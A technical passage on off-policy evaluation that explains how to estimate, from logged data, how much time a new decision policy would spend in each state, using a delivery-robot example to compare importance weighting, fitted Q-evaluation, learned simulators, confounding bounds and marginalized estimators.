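# Estimating where a new policy will spend its time before it is deployed

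## What state visitation is and why logs misreport it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision policy would perform, using data that another policy collected. A hospital considering a new dosing rule, or a warehouse considering a new robot controller, usually has a long record of the old one and good reason not to test the new one on patients or around staff. That record is only partly informative about the new policy, because a policy's decisions affect which situations it faces later. If the old controller was cautious, its record contains few of the difficult situations that a bolder controller would get into more often, and any average over that record, whether of delay or of collisions, reflects the cautious controller's mix of situations. This mix, meaning how much of its time a policy spends in each situation, is usually called state visitation.

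Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* how fast the gap between the states in a log and the states a policy visits can widen. Suppose a policy learns by imitation from a log that shows the correct action in every state, and it errs at a rate ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes. If the policy instead learns from correct actions for the states it visits itself, the bound improves to Hε.

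### The decision process and its log

The standard model is the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the current situation, an action $a$ is what the decision-maker does in it, and a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Every step yields a reward, a number that scores its outcome.

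The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, weights whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Economists tend to interpret it as impatience. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that the same arithmetic describes a process that continues with probability $\gamma$ after each step and otherwise starts over. This second interpretation is easier to picture when the question is about time spent.

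A log is a set of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The logging policy produced the log, and the candidate policy is the new rule being audited (most papers call these the behavior policy and the target policy). The auditor normally knows the candidate's action probabilities, since the candidate is a program or a written rule, but doesn't know the transition probabilities and may not know the logging policy either. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) notes that real logs often come from several policies whose action probabilities nobody recorded.

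The running example is a delivery robot that is either on the open floor or in a crowded corridor. At each step it takes a short route or a long one. The short route tends to lead into the corridor, which is hard to get out of.

| Current state | Route taken | Chance that the next state is the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Short | 0.5 |
| Floor | Long | 0.1 |
| Corridor | Short | 0.8 |
| Corridor | Long | 0.3 |

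Runs start on the floor and end with probability 0.1 after each step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ and the average run lasts ten steps. The logging policy takes the short route 20% of the time in either state, while the candidate policy always takes it.

### Occupancy and flow balance

The discounted occupancy of a state-action pair is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

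where the probabilities are those that arise under policy $\pi$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the occupancies of all pairs add up to one, so they are shares of time. Summing over actions gives the occupancy of a state, $d^{\pi}(s)$. Because the robot's runs really do end at random, the plain share of corridor steps in a large log already equals the logging policy's discounted occupancy of the corridor. Where runs have a fixed length and the discount only expresses a preference, the count has to give step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, which is how Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, compute the occupancy of a log.

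Nobody needs to add up the infinite sum. Time spent in a state must equal time started there plus time flowing in from earlier states:

$$d^{\pi}(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. This is flow balance. Nachum and colleagues describe it as conservation of flow, and observe that it runs backwards compared with the usual equations of reinforcement learning: it ties a state to its predecessors, while a value function ties a state to its successors. It also characterizes occupancy completely. As Li and colleagues state it, a set of non-negative numbers satisfies the balance if and only if some policy has those numbers as its occupancy, so no policy, however clever, can allocate its time in a way that violates the equation.

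For the robot the balance reduces to one unknown, the corridor's share $c$. No run starts in the corridor, so all corridor time is inflow. Under the candidate,

$$c = 0.9\,[\,0.5(1-c) + 0.8c\,], \qquad\text{hence } 0.73c = 0.45 \text{ and } c = 0.616.$$

Under the logging policy the chance of moving from floor to corridor is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the chance of staying in the corridor is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Then

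$$c = 0.9\,[\,0.18(1-c) + 0.40c\,], \qquad\text{hence } 0.802c = 0.162 \text{ and } c = 0.202.$$

The corridor takes up 20.2% of the log but would take up 61.6% of the candidate policy's time. In an average run of ten steps, that is about two corridor steps in the log and six under the candidate.

### The correction ratio

The correction ratio $w(s,a)$ is the candidate's occupancy of a pair divided by that pair's share of the log, $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$, with $D$ standing for the log. For any quantity $g$ that depends on the state and action,

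$$\sum_{s,a} d^{D}(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,g(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,g(s,a).$$

The left side is a weighted average over the log, and the right side is the average under the candidate. They are equal because $d^{D}$ times $w$ is $d^{\pi}$ by definition. This requires only that every pair the candidate reaches has a positive share of the log.

The robot's state ratios are 0.616/0.202 = 3.05 for the corridor and 0.384/0.798 = 0.48 for the floor. The candidate takes the short route five times as often as the logging policy did, so the ratios for short-route pairs are five times the state ratios. The ratios for long-route pairs are zero.

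| State and route | Share of the log | Share under the candidate | Correction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, short | 4.0% | 61.6% | 15.26 |
| Corridor, long | 16.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Floor, short | 16.0% | 38.4% | 2.40 |
| Floor, long | 63.8% | 0% | 0 |

Suppose a step takes 4 seconds on the floor and 10 in the corridor. The plain average over the log is 5.2 seconds. Weighting each record by its ratio gives the candidate's true average, 7.7 seconds, from the fifth of the records in which the robot took the short route. The same weights would work for estimating battery drain or near-collisions. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) stress in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio depends on the policy and the transitions, not on the reward, so a single estimate of it can be used for many questions without a new model for each.

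Weighting each record by the ratio of action probabilities corrects for what the candidate does in each state, but not for how often it reaches that state. The ratio is 5 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the corridor's share comes out as 5 × 4.0% (20.2% with unrounded figures), exactly the same as in the uncorrected log. The weighted records estimate what would happen if the robot took the short route once from the situations that the logging policy had got it into.

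Policy learning has long used this shortcut. Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, remark that earlier methods for improving a policy from another policy's data generally ignored the mismatch in visited states. In their simulations, correcting the mismatch led to significantly better policies. Levine and colleagues grant that using the log's states biases the result, but report that learning often works reasonably well anyway. That may be true when the goal is to find a direction in which to improve a policy, but an auditor who uses the log's states to estimate how much time the robot will spend in the corridor will be off by a factor of three.

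With two states and two routes, an auditor could of course estimate the four transition probabilities from the log and solve for the shares directly. With thousands of states, or continuous ones, that soon becomes impractical. Flow balance still helps, because putting $d^{D}w$ in place of $d^{\pi}$ turns it into an equation for the ratio:

$$d^{D}(s')\,w(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d^{D}(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

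Here $w(s')$ is the ratio for the state as a whole. Everything except $w$ is now an average over starting states or logged transitions, which we can approximate from samples.

### Why weighting whole runs fails

Statisticians had an older remedy, which needs no occupancies at all. Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight equal to the run's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the logging policy. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. What remains is a product of action ratios, one per step:

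$$W = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

with $\mu$ for the logging policy and $H$ for the number of steps. The weighted average of the runs' outcomes is unbiased so long as the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. The robot's log meets that condition.

In a run of 20 steps, the candidate always takes the short route. The proportion of logged runs of that length that do the same is $0.2^{20}$, or about $10^{-14}$. Each of these has a weight of $5^{20}$, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, and all other runs have weight zero. The expected weight is one, as it should be, but the variance is also about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. A log of a million such runs has roughly one chance in a hundred million of containing any run with nonzero weight. In practice the estimate is therefore zero, and the auditor sees no scatter that would reveal the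 problem. Each further step multiplies the expected squared weight by 5 and the chance of a run lasting that long by 0.9, so the variance over runs of all lengths is infinite.

Two common refinements reduce the problem but don't remove it. Per-decision weighting applies to each reward only the action ratios up to that step, so early rewards avoid extreme weights, but the twentieth still has a weight of $5^{20}$. Self-normalized weighting divides by the total weight, which in the robot's log would almost always mean dividing by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. In a model of engine replacement, a logging policy tosses a fair coin at each of four decisions, and the candidate follows a fixed rule. Only one of twelve logged runs agrees with the candidate at every decision. That run gets a weight of 16 and alone determines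 the estimate, which is 2.97 against a true value of 2.05. With ten decisions per run, the self-normalized estimate was undefined in 21 of 40 simulated logs.

A candidate that never varies its action is an extreme case, but randomized policies have the same problem. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) give a short argument for why in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of $H$ terms, so in a long run it is approximately normal. The weight is then approximately log-normal, and its variance grows exponentially with $H$. Rawat computed this growth exactly for a five-state model of a home-visiting programme for families, in which both policies randomize. Rawat then compared it with the variance of the ratio between the two policies' state distributions.

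| Steps per run | Variance of the whole-run weight | Variance of the state ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

When he instead estimated the whole-run variance from 100,000 simulated runs, his estimate for 64 steps was lower than his estimate for 32, because the runs that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear in the simulation. An auditor who relies on the observed spread of the weights can be misled in the same way.

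Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a bound on the estimation error that is proportional to $\sqrt{C^H/n}$ for $n$ runs of $H$ steps, provided no single action ratio exceeds $C$. The robot has $C = 5$, so each extra step requires five times as many runs to keep the bound the same. The bound avoids this exponential growth only when $C$ is within about $1/H$ of one, which means the candidate hardly differs from the policy already in use. They also show that the difficulty can be unnecessary, using a process with a single state and two actions that are equally common in the log. Even a modest log contains enough information about both actions, but whole-run weighting of a policy that always picks the first action still has exponential variance. This is because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate branch of a growing tree, although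 every branch passes through the same state.

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by applying the weights to state distributions instead of whole runs, and they gave a method for estimating the state ratio from logged transitions. They illustrate it with a ring of states in which the logging policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability and the candidate moves counterclockwise with the same probability. Whole-run weights become extremely variable as runs get longer, but by symmetry each policy spends equal time in every state, so the state ratio is one and the only correction needed is the action ratio for a single step. Xie, Ma and Wang called their version, which tracks a separate state distribution at each step, marginalized importance sampling, and the name now covers the whole approach. For the robot, the correction ratios in the table above have a variance of 9.3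 over the log, regardless of run length.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that the ratio for a state-action pair at a given step is the average of the run weights up to that step, taken over all logged runs that reach the pair at that step. Averaging removes variation, which is why Levine and colleagues say that an estimator with state ratios has no greater variance than one with run weights. This holds for the reward at any one step but can fail for the sum over steps, because the weighted rewards at different steps may be correlated in ways that increase the variance of the sum. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed a two-step problem in which whole-run weighting has a variance of 0.23 and weighting by the exact ratios has a variance of 0.32. For long horizons, they show that the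 variance of whole-run weighting grows exponentially under mild assumptions, and that in some cases the ratios reduce this growth to the square of the horizon.

All of this gain comes from pooling runs that reach the same state. If the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next, such as whether a shift change has just filled the corridor, different situations look the same in the log, and pooling them can give the wrong ratio. Whole-run weighting doesn't assume that the recorded state is complete, so, as Jiang and Xie note, it applies directly to partially observed problems. An auditor could restore the Markov property by defining the state as the entire history, but then each run would again be its own branch of the tree and the ratio would again be the product of action ratios.

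## Choosing what to estimate and checking the log

The 61.6% figure is the share of its time that the robot would spend in the corridor, not how often it would enter. It assumes that every run starts on the floor and ends at random, after ten steps on average. An auditor of a real system has to decide what to measure, how runs end and where they start before picking an estimator, because the estimator will return a number even if these points are unsettled.

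### Defining the question

The auditor has to define the states of concern from fields in the log. If the log records the robot's position but not its distance to the nearest person, the auditor can't use it to estimate how long the robot will spend too close to people. Let $g(s,a)$ be 1 in the states of concern and 0 elsewhere. The average of $g$ under the candidate's occupancy is then the share of time it spends in those states. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, used costs of this kind to constrain policies learned from logs. One cost was 1 whenever an agent crossing a frozen lake stepped into a hole, and another was 1 whenever a simulated racing car braked. They also used a graded cost, the car's distance from the centre of its lane. A graded cost makes more sense where some violations are worse than others.

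The braking cost depends on the action, so estimating it requires state-action occupancy, while state occupancy is enough for the corridor. The auditor knows $\pi$ and can convert one into the other using $d^{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. To weight a logged transition with a state ratio, the auditor must also multiply by $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$, which requires the logging policy's action probabilities. A state-action ratio already includes that factor, and the method of Nachum and colleagues can fit this ratio when $\mu$ is unknown.

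The horizon matters more than one might expect. If the robot's runs never end, flow balance loses its discount and its starting term, and the candidate's corridor share solves

$$c = 0.5(1-c) + 0.8c, \qquad\text{hence } 0.7c = 0.5 \text{ and } c = 0.714.$$

The discounted share is ten points lower because every run begins on the floor and the average run is short.

| Question about the corridor | Logging policy | Candidate |
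|---|---|---|
| Share of the first five steps | 17.2% | 51.1% |
| Share of time when runs end with probability 0.1 after each step | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Long-run share when runs never end | 23.1% | 71.4% |
| Chance that a run ending with probability 0.1 ever enters | 61.8% | 81.8% |

The discounted share suits a process that stops or restarts at random. For a robot that works all day without returning to its starting point, the long-run share is the better choice, and Kallus and Zhou (2020) define visitation that way in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. When runs have a natural length, Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest basing the horizon on the typical length in the log, but warn that the candidate policy may change that length. For example, a better treatment policy might discharge patients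 earlier or keep them alive longer. If what happens during a run affects when it ends, it seems safer to add a "finished" state and treat ending as another transition.

In the last row of the table, the candidate triples the time in the corridor but raises the chance of ever entering it by only a third. The chance of entering is not an occupancy of the recorded states, so to estimate it the auditor can end each run on entry or add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has entered the corridor yet. The frozen lake needs no such change because falling into a hole already ends the run. The total cost there, apart from discounting, is the probability of falling in.

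The discounted share also depends on where runs start. If they began in the corridor, the candidate's discounted share would be 75.3% instead of 61.6%. The long-run share would still be 71.4%, because the effect of the start state disappears over time. The estimate should use the start-state distribution that the auditor expects at deployment, which may differ from the one in the log.

### Three routes to an answer

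Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced, estimates a policy's long-run reward by repeated regression. With $g$ as the reward, the long-run reward is the discounted number of steps in the states of concern, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives the share of time. FQE starts from any guess $Q_0$. In round $k$ it computes a target for every logged transition,

$$y = g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a'),$$

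and regresses the targets on the logged states and actions to get $Q_k$. The next state comes from the log, but the next action comes from the candidate, so the procedure needs no logging probabilities.

If the robot's value estimates start at zero and there is enough data to make each regression exact, the estimated value of the short route from the floor is 0 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.98 after three. It converges to 6.164, and a tenth of that is the 61.6% found earlier. As Tang and Wiens point out, the number of rounds acts as a horizon. An auditor would report 36.7% after ten rounds and still only 61.3% after fifty.

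The error bound of Le and colleagues includes the sampling error of the regressions, the error from stopping early, and a term for failures of completeness. Completeness means that applying the update above to any function in the regression class gives another function in that class. The bound multiplies these errors by a factor that grows with the horizon, from about 30 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Converting the value into a share of time divides the bound by 10 and 100 respectively, which leaves it about three times larger at the longer horizon.

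Each new question or candidate policy requires a new series of regressions. Tang and Wiens compared 96 candidate policies for treating simulated sepsis patients with a horizon of 20, which comes to 1,920 regressions. New start states require almost no extra computation, because the auditor only has to average the finished $Q$ over them. FQE therefore suits one or two well-defined questions about a few candidates.

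A learned simulator is the second option. The auditor fits a model of the transitions once, runs the candidate in it from the start states, and counts visits. This produces whole runs, so it can also answer questions that no occupancy answers, such as how long the longest spell in the corridor lasts. Its weakness is model error. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use an exact expression for the effect of that error. When $g$ is known, so that only the transitions can be wrong, it reads

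$$V - \hat V = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\hat V(s').$$

Here $V$ is the candidate's true value averaged over the start states, $\hat V$ is the simulator's, and $\hat V(s')$ is the simulator's value from state $s'$. Each mistake counts in proportion to the time the candidate spends where the simulator makes it. If the simulator gives the robot a 0.7 probability of staying in the corridor on the short route, when the true probability is 0.8, it puts the corridor share at 54.9%. The same mistake about the long route wouldn't affect this estimate, because the candidate never takes that route. But the short route in the corridor makes up only 4% of the log, so a simulator can predict logged transitions well on average and still be wrong about most of what the candidate will do. Ariq and Ahmad found simulators that ranked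 policies well despite misjudging their returns, but an auditor who needs to know how much time the robot will spend in the corridor can't rely on ranking alone.

Simulators that engineers build by hand have a similar problem, and *RoboFQE* (2026) applies FQE to recorded robot runs partly to avoid it.

Unlike FQE, the third option, the correction ratio, depends on the start distribution but not on $g$. One fit therefore serves every question, including any added later, but a different start distribution, discount or candidate requires a new fit. The ratio best suits an audit of one candidate in a settled deployment when the list of concerns is long or unfinished.

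### Missing history

All three routes pool transitions that look the same in the log, so they share most of their assumptions. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, names the Markov assumption and stationarity as the two central ones. Stationarity means that the transition probabilities don't change over time.

To check whether the recorded state leaves out relevant history, the auditor can split the logged transitions by what happened earlier. If, with the same route chosen, a robot that has just entered the corridor leaves sooner than one that has been there for five steps, the record needs a field for time in the corridor. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal test that fits one model predicting forward in time and another predicting backward, and combines them to remove the bias that either would cause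 alone.

Shi reports this test and a later variant on eight weeks of hourly records of glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. Both tests rejected the hypothesis that the last one, two or three hours were enough to predict what came next, but neither rejected the hypothesis that four hours were enough. On a scale where zero means glucose was always in the normal range, dosing policies learned with a one-hour state had an estimated return of −90.8, compared with −52.6 for a four-hour state. With only six patients, a failure to reject is weak evidence, and the older test's p-values for four hours and more were mostly between 0.07 and 0.10, so it is probably best to treat four hours as a minimum.

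Each extra hour of history divides the same records among more states, leaving fewer for each. Sometimes no fixed amount of history is enough. Shi also describes a simulated game in which a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and mishears 15% of the time. With at least 100 logged games, the test almost always rejected every history length up to seven steps. Such a result suggests that something important was never recorded.

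### Hidden causes of actions and outcomes

Suppose a dispatcher chose the routes in the robot's log and could see whether the building was busy, which the log doesn't record. It is busy half the time, independently from step to step. From the floor, the short route leads into the corridor with probability 0.8 at busy times and 0.2 at quiet ones, which averages to the 0.5 in the original example. The dispatcher takes it 8% of the time when the building is busy and 32% when it is quiet. Among the logged uses of the short route from the floor, the share that lead into the corridor is then

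$$\frac{0.08\times 0.8 + 0.32\times 0.2}{0.08+0.32} = 0.32.$$

With 0.32 in place of 0.5, the estimate of the candidate's corridor share falls from 61.6% to 50.7%, and collecting more of the same data won't correct the error. The cause is confounding, which means that an unrecorded factor influences both the action and what happens next.

*Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a log of insulin injections that omits meals and exercise, which affect both glucose and the timing of injections. In the paper's simulations, standard estimators converged to wrong answers as the log grew, while the paper's estimator, which uses state ratios, came close to the truth. However, this estimator needs a model of how likely each value of the hidden factor is given the recorded states and actions,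 which an auditor often won't have.

The alternative is to compute a range. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes that without further assumptions the range is typically too wide to be useful, so the auditor has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the logged actions. Kallus and Zhou set this limit with a number $\Gamma$. For every state and action, the odds of the action given the hidden factor may differ from its odds in the log by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. They then search over all state ratios compatible with the log, flow balance and this limit, and report the lowest and highest resulting values.

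In the dispatcher example, the odds of the short route are 0.25 in the log but 0.087 at busy times, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 2.9. If the auditor knows that only the short route from the floor is affected, the corridor share under the candidate lies between 33% and 68%. This range is wide, but it contains the true 61.6%, and even its lower end is about twice the 17% that the robot spends in the corridor under the dispatcher. Kallus and Zhou ran a similar test on a two-state random walk. Each action appeared in the log about half the time, but a hidden factor moved its probability between 1/4 and 3/4. At $\Gamma = 3$, their bounds contained the true value for every version of the walk they tried.

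Their method assumes that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. This holds if the factor is a fixed trait of a patient or is drawn afresh at each step, but not if the robot's own earlier routes cause the crowding. They argue that some such restriction is unavoidable, since otherwise the bounds may have to widen exponentially with the horizon. Limiting the error of each action ratio separately has a similar problem, because the errors multiply over a run. Their method also requires discrete states, and the exact calculation is practical only when there are few of them.

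The log alone will rarely reveal confounding, so the auditor has to find out how the actions were chosen. If a program chose them and the log holds every input it used, there is no confounding. If a person chose them, the auditor can ask what that person looked at, and then raise $\Gamma$ until the conclusion changes. A conclusion that holds only up to $\Gamma = 1.1$ is weak if, for example, the dispatcher could see the corridor through a window and may have acted on things the log doesn't record.

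### Changing dynamics, start states and action probabilities

Stationarity is easier to check within the log. The auditor can compare transition frequencies from the same state and action in earlier and later months, or between day and night shifts. If they differ by time of day, adding the hour to the state may fix the problem. If they differ because of a permanent change, such as a new layout, the auditor will probably have to discard the older records.

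A log can't show changes that happen after it ends, and deployment may cause some of them. If a hundred robots all switch to the short route, the corridor will be more crowded than it was for one. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allow every transition probability to rise or fall by up to a factor $\Lambda$ and estimate the best and worst values that could result. Their method combines a version of FQE with the correction ratio for the worst-case environment. For the robot, $\Lambda = 1.25$ gives a corridor share between 52.6% and 68.9%. They point out that such a range is hard to estimate even if the candidate policy produced the log, because changed transitions lead the same policy to different states.

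If someone extracted the log by date, the first record of a run may come from the middle of that run, and treating it as a start state makes too many runs appear to begin in the corridor. The auditor should look for an explicit start marker and compare the marked records with the situations expected at deployment. Kallus and Zhou warn that an unrepresentative log gives some groups of people too much weight in the result and others too little, so this comparison is worth making for each group.

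State ratios and whole-run weights require the logging policy's action probabilities, while FQE, simulators and state-action ratios work without them. If the log doesn't contain these probabilities, Tang and Wiens estimate them by counting actions in each state, or with a classifier when states are continuous. If the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate does, $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ should average to about one over the logged actions in any large group of states. An average far from one means the estimated probabilities are wrong for those states.

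### Logging policies that depend on history

A logging policy may depend on past events, as when a controller avoids a route for a while after a delay. This does little harm if the recorded state is complete, because the next state still depends only on the current state and action. If part of the state is hidden, the policy's dependence on past events can make a seemingly good log almost useless, as Jajoo (2026) proved with a small example in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*.

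An agent travels for $H$ steps along one of two lanes that look identical in the log. At each step it can continue in its lane, pass an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or pass a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. At the end it gets a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. Two possible worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The candidate policy always continues, so it spends the whole run in lane 0 in one world and in lane 1 in the other. The logging policy chooses its first action uniformly at random. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 if it has not yet used a gate, and otherwise repeats the last gate with probability 2/3. In both cases, the other two actions each have probability 1/6.

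Passing a gate erases the effect of the first step, so only logged runs that never pass a gate can help identify which world this is. Their share is $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^{H-2}$, or about one in 22,000 when $H = 24$. Yet the log does well on the coverage conditions that theorists had proposed for such problems. At every step, each action has probability at least 1/6 and each lane holds at least a third of the runs. The logged steps that follow also differ enough to tell the lanes apart on average. None of the constants measuring these properties gets worse as $H$ grows.

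Jajoo proved that estimating the candidate's value to within 1/8, with failure probability $\delta$, still takes a number of logged runs proportional to $(3/2)^H\log(1/\delta)$. This holds for every estimator, even one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of both possible worlds. To succeed with 90% probability, the best estimator needs 43 logged runs at $H = 4$ and 143,982 at $H = 24$, whereas seven runs of the candidate itself would be enough at any horizon.

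The theorem shows that these coverage conditions do not in general guarantee that a log of moderate size is sufficient, where "moderate" means polynomial in the horizon and the coverage constants. It does not rule out guarantees under stronger conditions, for example that the logging policy depends less and less on events as they recede into the past, or that the hidden states can be distinguished by what follows each particular history and not just on average. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often real logs behave this way.

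An auditor can find out what the logging policy kept in memory and add it to the state. In Jajoo's example, this doesn't make the estimate any easier, but it makes the problem visible. The candidate spends its entire run in states marked "no gate used so far", but only one run in 22,000 in a 24-step log is still in such a state by the last step.

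## Estimating visitation by carrying the start states forward

Flow balance is an equation to solve, but an auditor can also apply it repeatedly. Take any guess at how the candidate policy divides its time, move that guess one step forward under the candidate, mix in the start states with weight $1-\gamma$, and use the result as the next guess. For the robot, begin with the log's division of time between floor and corridor and let the candidate choose the routes. Each round then replaces the corridor's share $c$ with

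$$0.9\,[\,0.5(1-c)+0.8c\,] = 0.45 + 0.27c.$$

Starting from 20.2%, this gives 50.5% after one round, then 58.6%, 60.8% and 61.4%, on the way to 61.6%.

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.27, which is the discount, 0.9, times 0.3. The second factor arises because the robot's chance of being in the corridor at the next step is 0.3 higher if it is there now than if it is on the floor. After four rounds, only about a third of the weight comes from true start states. The other $0.9^4$, or 66%, still comes from logged states, carried forward four steps under the candidate policy. The estimate is still good because the robot's position four steps ago hardly affects where it is now. If the robot tended to stay in the same area for the whole run, only the discount would shrink the error, and the same accuracy would take about 50 rounds.

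The auditor doesn't know the 0.5 and the 0.8 and has to estimate each round from records. The methods do this differently, so they require different data in the log.

### Counting in small state spaces

The marginalized estimator of Xie and colleagues handles runs of a fixed length $H$ and keeps a separate state distribution for each step. It carries the distribution from one step to the next with

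$$\hat d_t^{\pi}(s') = \sum_s \hat P_t^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,\hat d_{t-1}^{\pi}(s), \qquad \hat P_t^{\pi}(s'\mid s) = \frac{1}{n_{t-1}(s)}\sum_{i:\,s\to s'}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s)}{\mu(a_i\mid s)}.$$

Here $n_{t-1}(s)$ is the number of logged runs in state $s$ at step $t-1$, and the sum on the right covers those that go on to $s'$. Of 1,000 robot records on the floor, about 200 show the short route, and about 100 of those lead into the corridor. Each has an action ratio of 5, so the estimated chance of moving from the floor to the corridor is 500/1,000, or 0.5. Starting on the floor and applying such estimates at each step gives corridor shares of 0, 50, 65, 69.5 and 70.9% over the first five steps. Their average is 51.1%, which matches the candidate's corridor share given earlier for those steps.

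Unlike whole-run weighting, this estimator averages over all the runs that pass through a state before it multiplies, so no single record ever has a weight of $5^{20}$. Errors from early steps do carry over into later ones, and a crude analysis would have them snowball exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimated state share grows at most in proportion to the step number. For the total reward over a run, their bound on the mean squared error is

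$$\frac{4}{n}\,\tau_a\tau_s\left(H\sigma^2 + H^3R_{\max}^2\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $\tau_a$ the largest action ratio, $\tau_s$ the largest state ratio at any step, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the reward and $R_{\max}$ the largest expected reward. A share of time is a total divided by $H$, so its squared error grows only as $H/n$. For the robot over 20 steps, $\tau_a$ is 5 and $\tau_s$ about 3.1. With a million runs the bound puts the typical error in the corridor's share at 3.5 percentage points or less.

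The best possible dependence on the horizon is $H^2$ for the total reward, so this estimator loses a factor of $H$. Xie and colleagues conjectured that the loss is unavoidable when actions are continuous or very numerous. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can be avoided when the number of actions is limited. The number of short-route records among 1,000 on the floor varies by chance, typically by about 13. If the log contains 213 instead of 200, the weights add up to 1,065 instead of 1,000, and the estimated probabilities of where the robot goes next add up to 1.065 instead of 1. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem in their experiments by rescaling the state shares to add up to one at every step. Yin and Wang avoid it by dividing by the actual number of short-route records. They estimate $P(s'\mid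 s,a)$ by counting and then apply the candidate's own action probabilities, so they don't need the logging policy's. As they acknowledge, such estimators are essentially model-based. For the robot, the method amounts to estimating the four transition probabilities directly.

Weighting by action ratios is still useful when each state appears often in the log but some combinations of state, action and next state do not. It can also handle some gaps in the log. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, the log identified the state only at every other step, so they multiplied the action ratios across each gap and treated the identified states as consecutive states of the chain.

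Both kinds of counting need enough visits. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) lists the usual conditions: the logging policy reaches every state with positive probability at every step, and the state and action ratios are finite. States that the candidate never reaches don't matter. If a state that the candidate does reach is missing from the log at some step by chance, the estimator gives it no weight at that step, and the probability that should have passed through it is missing from all later steps too. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the auditor can pool the data from all steps before counting, which makes such gaps much rarer.

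Keeping the steps separate also helps when runs are short. Xie and colleagues simulated 64-step runs of a task with two states, one of which the agent could never leave. An estimator built on long-run state shares did not improve with more data, because in the long run the agent spends all its time in the state it can't leave.

### The variational power method

With continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so counting doesn't work. *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2020) presents the variational power method, which replaces counting with a fitted function, such as a neural network. The standard power method repeatedly multiplies a distribution by the transition matrix until the distribution stops changing.

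Write $x$ for a state-action pair, and $x'$ for the recorded next state together with an action drawn from the candidate. If $w_k$ is the current guess at the correction ratio, the next one should be

$$w_{k+1}(x') = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,d_0(x') + \gamma\sum_x d^{D}(x)\,w_k(x)\,P^{\pi}(x'\mid x)}{d^{D}(x')},$$

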